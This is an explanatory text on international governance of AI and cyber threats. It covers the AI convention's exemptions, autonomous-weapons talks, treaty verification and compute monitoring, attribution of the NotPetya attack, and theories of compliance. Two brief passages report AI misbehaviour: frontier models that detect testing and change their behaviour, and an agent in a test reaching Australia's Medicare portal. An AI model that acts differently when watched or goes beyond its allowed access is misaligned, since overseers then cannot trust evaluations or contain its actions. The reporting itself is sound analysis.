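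The exemptions are wide as well. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An internal test like the one that led an OpenAI agent into Australia's Medicare portal might meet that condition and so be covered. Even then, the US government would have to ratify the convention, and it could then choose the looser option for private companies. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

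The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories to the convention, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Ukraine and the United States. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so in mid-October. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from states that are. Even if all four had arrived in late October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

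Governments that sign a binding treaty on AI gain a reputation for supporting it while putting off its duties. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", a term that Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains for Hungarian readers. Signing has some legal effect, since a signatory should not take steps that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the duties are so broad that it is hard to think of a policy that would clearly do so.

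Portfolio suggests several reasons for the delay. Parliaments are slow, and some governments may need new laws first. Ratification would also set up a conference of the parties, which could over time develop shared expectations about what the vague duties require. Competitors outside the convention would remain free of them. The EU had less to lose because it had already imposed detailed rules on its own market.

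### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They decided in 2013 to start these talks, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later urged them to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

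They did not meet that deadline. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to spend two years developing rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the discussions would clarify which weapons states could prohibit under the laws of war and which they could regulate. The decision leaves open whether the result will be legally binding.

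About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). The same article describes negotiators arguing over a few words until after four in the morning, and cites diplomats who said Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. *The Science Diplomat* reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Any of the 128 parties can block a decision, so the majority had to accept a weaker text or none.

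Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. They add that a machine may sometimes aim more accurately than a frightened soldier. Supporters answer that these rules require human judgement about each situation, and that it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a machine errs. A compromise could ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest, but states would still have to agree on how much human control is enough.

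Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The campaigners are right that the mandate doesn't commit any state to give up any weapon. But the discussions are no longer open-ended, because the parties now have a deadline and a text to produce.

Some observers think that states should prepare to negotiate outside the 1980 convention, as they did for anti-personnel landmines. The convention's parties could not agree on a landmine ban in 1996, so Canada and others wrote a separate treaty in 1997 without giving any state a veto. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons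 could still stigmatize them without the main military powers, but its members would face the same pressure to leave in wartime.

### When governments accept binding rules

Sovereignty costs explain the differences between these cases better than credibility does. Cybercrime is mostly an assurance problem and has the most precise treaty in force, while autonomous weapons are much closer to a collaboration problem and have no rules yet. Credibility alone would predict the opposite, with the hardest law where states are most tempted to cheat. A government that promises to prosecute fraudsters is restricting private people whom it usually wants to catch anyway, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict its own army.

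States can agree on binding offences as long as they agree on who the criminals are, but a shared interest in stopping some crimes is not enough. Russia and its critics both want to stop online fraud, but Russia also wants to treat "extremists" as criminals under the same treaty. The proposed protocol would cover people whom many governments do not regard as criminals.

Existing law also makes agreement easier. The drafters of the UN convention could borrow offences from the Budapest Convention and procedures from earlier UN crime treaties, and the EU could point to its AI Act. But such models have not been decisive. The 1980 convention already has protocols on several weapons, including one its parties added in 1995 that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine already use drones with some autonomy, and other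 armies are buying them.

Governments may also be slow to join a treaty that barely restricts their militaries. The AI convention leaves out defence and lets governments exempt national security, but only the EU had ratified it by October. Governments apparently hesitate to limit their commercial policy too, at least while their competitors have not done so. Conversely, states sometimes agree to give up weapons they value. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they allowed inspections. Each gained more from the removal of the other's missiles than it lost by giving up its own. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

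By the end of 2028, the Geneva talks will further test whether states accept binding limits on weapons they find useful. A ban on autonomous weapons that no army wants would fit the pattern of the ban on blinding lasers. If Russia and the United States accepted binding limits on drones their forces already use, it would show that losing military capability is a weaker obstacle to a treaty than the record so far suggests.

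## Checking whether states keep their commitments

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's factory gates and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles coming out. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and neither side had inspectors in place to settle the matter.

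Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment. It does not have to catch every violation, only enough to deter cheating. Methods range from relying on a company's own reports to stationing foreign inspectors next to its machines.

### Company reports and peer review

Self-reporting is the weakest method. In 2023 the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, opened a voluntary system for reporting on the code. Companies describe how they identify risks, manage them and assign responsibility, and the OECD publishes the answers.

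Nineteen organizations took part in the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of the first year, 25 companies had reported, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* calls a modest total for a G7 project. In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version with more closed questions, and more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

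The OECD lists the participants on its website but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The reports make companies easier to compare, and a false public statement could violate consumer law in a company's home country. But a careless developer can decline to take part or give vague answers. The reports also come from companies, so they reveal little about what governments are doing in secret.

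Binding rules have relied on self-reporting too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European, American and British arrangements it examined had an independent technical check on how much computing a developer used to train a model.

An honest report about an AI system can still mislead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so forcing the company to publish it would largely solve the problem. By contrast, some frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a developer could publish every test result truthfully and still give readers the wrong idea of how its model behaves in ordinary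 use.

Peer review adds outside judges. In the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, experts from other countries assess each member's laws and how well they work. Ansari reports a proposal to copy this for AI computing. Governments would make cloud companies identify their largest customers, then review one another's enforcement, without a treaty. The method suits promises to police private companies, but it is much less useful when the government itself is the suspect, because the reviewers examine laws and supervision and don't search for secret laboratories.

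### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The usual model for stronger checks is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material. The work proceeds as follows:

1. **Declaration.** The state reports all its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
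2. **Accounting.** Each plant keeps books. Its opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal what the operator finds when it next measures the stock.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell on their next visit whether anyone has moved material.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count items, weigh some of them, send samples to laboratories and compare the results with the books.
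5. **Wider access.** Under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that more than 140 states have in force, the state also declares related activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
6. **Referral.** If the agency's board of 35 states finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself.

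The International Atomic Energy Agency operates over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Even with this equipment, its accounting of nuclear material has a margin of error. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, even if none had been stolen. Cameras and seals matter because accounting alone cannot show whether material has been stolen.

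The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to inspectors' failure to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. They discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991, although part of it was at a site they had been visiting regularly. They had been checking what Iraq declared and had little authority to look for anything else.

Inspectors caught North Korea through better measurement. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. The inspectors had done their job, but responding to the finding was up to governments, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

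### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on suspected sites. Its organization in The Hague, the OPCW, routinely inspects factories that members declare. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory:

1. The accusing state names the site and sets out its evidence.
2. The OPCW's executive council, which has 41 members, gets 12 hours to stop the inspection. Doing so takes a three-quarters majority, without the votes of the accuser and the accused.
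3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country.
4. The accused state must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. Inspectors can then watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.
5. The two sides negotiate over access, which must begin within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms the team enters, but it must then try to answer the suspicion in some other way.
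6. The team has up to 84 hours on site. It reports its findings, and the council considers whether the state broke the convention.

The inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, so the accused state and a few allies cannot block it. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. A state that makes a request may have to reveal how it learned of the site, invites a request to inspect its own sites in return, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The right to ask may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

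The timetable allows up to five days between notice and entry. That delay is tolerable when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, which leave traces that are hard to remove, but it would be far too long for inspecting a computer, whose owner can erase files in minutes.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and countable, and the largest data centres that use them are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a leading model in 2023. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

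Chips are easier to smuggle than plutonium because they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Finished AI models differ from warheads even more, because a country can hand over a copy of a model and still keep the original. Gomes notes that one website hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run reduced versions of many models on ordinary computers. Inspectors could oversee the making of a new model but would have little hope of recalling one already in circulation.

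AI also lacks a good equivalent of the 8-kilogram rule. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Researchers measure the computing used in a training run by its total number of operations, meaning additions and multiplications. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number required falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations using only about 1.2 × 10²² operations four years later. A fixed limit on computing would therefore permit more dangerous models every year.

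Secrecy complicates inspections of both nuclear and AI programs. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a reactor, but AI inspectors may need to examine a developer's model, data and code to confirm what a training run produced. These are the developer's most valuable property, and a rival government would like to steal them.

### Checking a limit on training runs

The most detailed plan for doing this comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

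- The developer really used its chips as it declared.
- The declared uses obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large hidden stock of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these violations inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, they have only about a 20% chance of catching a government that knows these odds.

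Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations and inspectors are checking a company with 10,000 chips. They would start with a register of the chips' serial numbers and locations, then visit the site to check a sample against it. The company would declare what the chips had done and save snapshots of each model during training. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the declaration is true, the results should closely match the company's snapshots.

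The inspectors would then add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, using records such as electricity consumption. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them do about 3.9 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. An error of 1% could hide 3.9 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit, but an error of 5% could hide nearly twice the limit. Like the inspectors at the plutonium plant, they would therefore need several kinds of evidence.

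Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers, for checking whether states keep their commitments on AI. Security features inside AI chips could record what software ran. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

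Baker and colleagues judge the three methods that rely on people closest to ready, since a protected channel for whistleblowers needs no new technology. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who reported a violation in an authoritarian state would risk a great deal. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip features and attached devices until substantial further research is done, and they don't estimate when that will be.

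Some of the technology exists in a basic form. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run a program on data that neither shows the other. A regulator could use it to test a model without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot partners had every reason to cooperate, but a hostile government would own the building that houses the chips and could take the chips apart.

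Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. "Near term" means that a method needs engineering but no basic research.

| Method | What it would tell inspectors | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips are where the owner says | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running heavy workloads | Usable now, for a rough picture |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
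| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Near term |
| Timing of signals from a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Near term, in software |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared run | Needs research |
| Start codes held by several governments | Whether all of them approved a run | Speculative |

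The methods that would help a treaty most are mainly in the lower half of the table. Billing records are useful to a national regulator, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and a government's use of its own data centre produces no billing records.

Some ratings in the upper half also need care. Ansari cites software that identifies AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Suppose it is right 95% of the time about every kind of work, and one job in 100 is AI training. Among 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

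Ansari estimates that counters and similar features on chips will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The key tools are therefore six to eight years away or more, in the early to mid-2030s. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to impose such features only until some time between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little room for delay. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and think owners could modify existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Both forecasts draw on the same 2024 study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, so they are not independent. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

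Inspectors who find a violation must still decide whether to blame the government or a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that reports a company before foreign inspectors notice is probably not its accomplice, while one that stays silent about something it should have seen looks more suspicious.

### A draft treaty and its critics

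*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns these ideas into a full treaty text. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if built with current methods. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties, but the MIRI text is far more specific.

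The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would face no controls. Some leading models of 2025 exceeded the upper limit, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Members would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Factories could continue making chips only if monitored.

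Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. Any member could request a challenge inspection, with access due within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the request, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons rules are much stronger because an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the council object. The draft partly makes up for this weakness with permanent monitoring of declared sites, but that would not cover secret sites, where challenge inspections are most needed.

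Other countries may object more to the division of power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run, including runs in Brazil or France. Members outside the council would have no vote on the limits. Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty needs the two leading powers above all and is easier to adjust when few governments must agree. Most of WAICO's founders joined an organization that gives them an equal vote, and would not want to trade that for this arrangement unless they shared MIRI's fears.

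The draft's most controversial part restricts research. Members would forbid work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and inspectors could interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. But they argue that without one, the computing power needed to build dangerous AI would fall each year until home computers had enough, and governments would then have to monitor those. This reasoning holds if one accepts the need for a lasting halt. But the ban would be very hard to check, since a new method may need only a few people and a whiteboard. An abusive government could also use lists of researchers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that the treaty would help authoritarians by arguing that a race would leave the most powerful technology in history to a handful of people.

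The draft may also be out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it did not seem that running existing models could speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once it could, inspectors would also have to oversee how people use models, which is more intrusive. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty drafted today would need to include that oversight.

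Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will for such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. Most readers will object to the premise about risk. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will find the treaty's burdens absurd, and no inspection system can settle that disagreement.

### Attribution and the NotPetya attack

Inspectors can't verify a promise not to attack other countries' networks by counting weapons, because the weapons are software that can be launched from an ordinary laptop. Checking therefore happens mostly after an attack, through attribution, which means establishing who carried it out. Technical attribution links an attack to particular tools, machines or people. Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit. Legal attribution means determining whether a state is responsible under international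 law, which is straightforward if the attackers were its own officers and much harder if they were freelancers.

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 went through all three. The malware demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock each computer, but researchers soon noticed that the code it showed victims was random. The attackers could not have derived a key from it, so paying was pointless and the ransom note was probably a disguise for sabotage.

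The Slovak security company ESET then examined the Ukrainian accounting software that had spread the malware and found a back door hidden in several of its updates, beginning in April. The back door collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could tell whose networks they were in. ESET also linked the attackers' tools to a group that had attacked Ukraine before. This was good evidence of a patient and well-resourced attacker with an interest in Ukraine, but it did not identify a government.

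Ukraine's security service accused Russia on 1 July 2017, but its allies took more than seven months to do so publicly. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded in November, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence was responsible. On 15 February, Britain said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" behind the attack. The United States made the same accusation that day, and Denmark, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also blamed Russia.

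The accusation came 233 days after the attack and about three months after the CIA reached its conclusion, so at least part of the delay was political. The British and American statements were a few paragraphs long and gave no technical evidence. Governments hold back such evidence to protect their sources, which leaves other countries to decide whether they trust the accuser.

The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned Russian military intelligence and several of its officers in March 2018. The European Union, whose members must all agree on sanctions, did not sanction the unit responsible until July 2020. The US indictment of six officers that October gave the public its fullest account of the attack, more than three years after it happened. The case against Russia is strong, but it depends on the combined work of private researchers and intelligence services, and few victims have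 access to both.

### Proposals for an international attribution body

Attackers sometimes plant false clues, so a government that retaliates on the first evidence may hit the wrong country. In February 2018, days before the NotPetya accusation, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it appeared to match tools used by North Korean hackers. Researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match, and American prosecutors later charged the same Russian unit with the attack.

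Mistakes like this are one argument for a neutral body to investigate attacks. Microsoft called for one in 2017 and compared it to the IAEA. That June, weeks before NotPetya, the RAND Corporation published *Stateless Attribution*, a study Microsoft had paid for. The study proposed a consortium of technical experts from companies and universities, with no government representatives, that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. Such a body could help small states without forensic teams, and its findings might persuade governments that distrust the United States and Britain.

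The comparison with the IAEA is weak, however. Nuclear inspectors enter the suspected country because it agreed to let them in. Cyber investigators would see the victim's computers and perhaps some hijacked machines the attack passed through, but not the attacker's offices. The evidence that ties an operation to a particular building often comes from spying, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to give it to a consortium that publishes its work. Experts from security companies would also have to consider their customers and home governments. Powerful states also prefer to decide for themselves whom to accuse and when.

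Chemical weapons again offer a more useful precedent. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators had samples, munition fragments and witnesses, and in 2020 they blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria and its ally Russia rejected the findings, even though a neutral body had made a careful public case. A body investigating cyberattacks would usually have less physical evidence.

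The narrower task of confirming technical evidence looks more achievable. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples. Its laboratories confirmed which nerve agent Britain had found, but left governments to judge who had used it. A network of laboratories could do the same for malware at a victim's request, confirming how an attack worked and which earlier tools it resembled. This would expose some false clues and weak accusations, though it would rarely identify a government. The ease of copying software would help, because laboratories in rival countries could all examine the same evidence.

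## Making states comply

A laboratory or inspector can expose a government that violates an agreement but cannot punish it, and no world police force exists to do so. States that want others to comply have to penalize violations or make compliance easier.

### Six routes to compliance

| Route | How it works | Weak point for AI and cyber threats |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | If one side stops complying, the other stops too | A state can't lawfully answer an attack on its hospitals by attacking hospitals |
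| Reputation | A known cheat gets worse terms in later deals | Outsiders may never learn who was responsible |
| Collective sanctions | Many states freeze assets or cut trade together | Each would rather let the others bear the cost |
| Loss of market access | A state that falls short loses customers or suppliers | Only those who control a market that others need can use it |
| Domestic law | National courts and agencies apply the treaty as their own law | Secret services often escape them |
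| Help with capacity | Richer states pay for training, staff or equipment | It does nothing about deliberate cheating |

Reciprocity and reputation work only if states know who has complied. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that scholars usually credit institutions with supplying this information but rarely explain how institutions do it.

The European Union has gone furthest in using domestic law to make states comply. Its members' courts apply EU law even where it conflicts with national statutes, so a company can sue its own government for breaking a European rule. No AI or cyber agreement between rival powers gives anyone a comparable right.

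### Management or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that treaties seldom need penalties. They assumed that states tend to comply, but admitted that nobody could prove it. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

They gave three reasons for the assumption. Governments are short of time and staff, and following an existing rule saves them from reconsidering it every day. Governments also help write the treaties they join, so the terms usually suit them. And officials generally accept that law binds them, so a colleague who proposes breaking a treaty will find it hard to persuade them.

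On this "managerial" view, most breaches are not deliberate. The rule's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack money or trained people, or the required changes may take years. The remedies are to clarify what the rule means, help states that are struggling to comply, and publish every state's compliance record. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organize, and usually only strong states can impose them.

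For example, in 1995 Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals that it could not stop making them by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and international donors paid to close the factories. Russia stopped production in 2000.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They imagined a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays few wrong notes, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

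Deeper agreements, which demand more change from states, create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need heavier punishment. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each round without cooperation costs a state 2, and suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth 0.8 of the same payoff now. If the other side catches a cheat after one round and withholds cooperation for *n* rounds, the cheat loses

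2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ) = 8 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Two rounds of punishment reduce a cheating state's payoff by 2.88, enough to deter a state that would gain 2 by cheating. Deterring a state that would gain 6 takes seven rounds, and even permanent punishment will not deter one that would gain more than 8. Downs and colleagues modelled tariffs in a similar way. In their example, two periods of retaliation could support a treaty that cut tariffs by 5%, but no length of retaliation could support a cut of more than about 37%.

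The history of trade rules fits this argument. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once. When members agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), with deadlines for rulings and a right to retaliate that only a unanimous vote could stop. But that system still depended on its strongest member, the United States, which has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can now appeal and leave the case unresolved.

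Downs and colleagues also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty among the main sea powers. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by a fifth. The managerial explanation partly fits the American excess, since the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra tonnage for protection against air and submarine attack. The cruisers are harder to excuse, because their builders were able to weigh them and hid the results.

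The two views make different predictions. If Chayes and Chayes are right, the states that break treaties should mostly be poor or badly organized, and help should bring them back into line. If Downs and colleagues are right, capable states should cheat in secret where they gain most, and deep agreements without penalties should be rare. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were deep and had no formal penalties, but they discount them because the Soviet Union was collapsing. That explanation is unconvincing for the 1987 missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it broke up.

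Cyberspace offers evidence for both views. The states that Western governments accuse of the worst attacks are highly capable and conceal what they do, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But a ministry that leaves its servers unpatched for years, allowing attackers to use them against others, probably needs technical help more than punishment.

It is also hard to tell whether a treaty changed its members' behavior or merely attracted states that already meant to comply. Political scientists have debated this question over an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting payments abroad. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out that a treaty can do both, so evidence that it attracted willing states does not show that it failed to bind them. The best test compares states that joined with similar states that did not, before and after the first group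 joined.

### What research on treaties has found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records and analysed 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* They found 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

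Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and GATT, a trade agreement, with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

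Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency, and is discouraging for AI and cyber agreements, most of which offer reporting at best. However, treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after they took legal force. This suggests that negotiating by itself changes governments' conduct, which gives the managerial school some support.

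The synthesis has serious limits:

- Fifty-three treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers tend to study those with good data.
- Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. The penalties would then be a sign of commitment, and adding them to another treaty might achieve little.
- To combine outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-score, which measures how hard it is to explain the result by chance. The score depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A study with a hundred times as many observations will typically score ten times as high for the same effect.
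- An average hides exceptions, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there was none. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty too.

The finding on enforcement is therefore suggestive, and it agrees with what Downs and colleagues had argued for other reasons. But it is a weak basis for Poirier and Hoffman's advice that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement provisions.

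### Countermeasures after a cyberattack

A state that suffers a cyberattack may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. A countermeasure, by contrast, is an act that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. For example, if one state's military hackers shut down another's port, the victim might disable the servers the hackers used, or respond without using computers by suspending a payment it owes under a treaty.

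The usual statement of the conditions is a 2001 text by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts:

1. The target must be a state that has broken a legal obligation to the victim. If the victim blames the wrong state, its own response is unlawful.
2. The aim must be to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
3. The victim must first ask the other state to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement if it has to act urgently to protect its rights.
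4. The response must be in proportion to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
5. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
6. It must end once the other state has complied.

These conditions suit a lasting breach, such as an illegal blockade, better than an attack that is over in hours and takes months to attribute. By the time the victim is sure who was responsible, the attack may have ended, and the victim can then take countermeasures only to obtain reparation. Britain has said since 2018 that a state need not always give warning, because a warning could expose secret capabilities. The first condition rules out countermeasures against a state that has only ignored a voluntary norm, so the dispute over which norms are already law affects when a victim may respond this way.

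Many small states could not carry out an effective countermeasure alone. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states that had not suffered an attack could take countermeasures in support of one that had. France rejected this view the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support it. The International Law Commission's text lets any state take "lawful measures" over a breach of duties owed to the whole world, without specifying whether these include countermeasures. On a similar point, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that Nicaragua's alleged acts against its neighbours did not justify American countermeasures.

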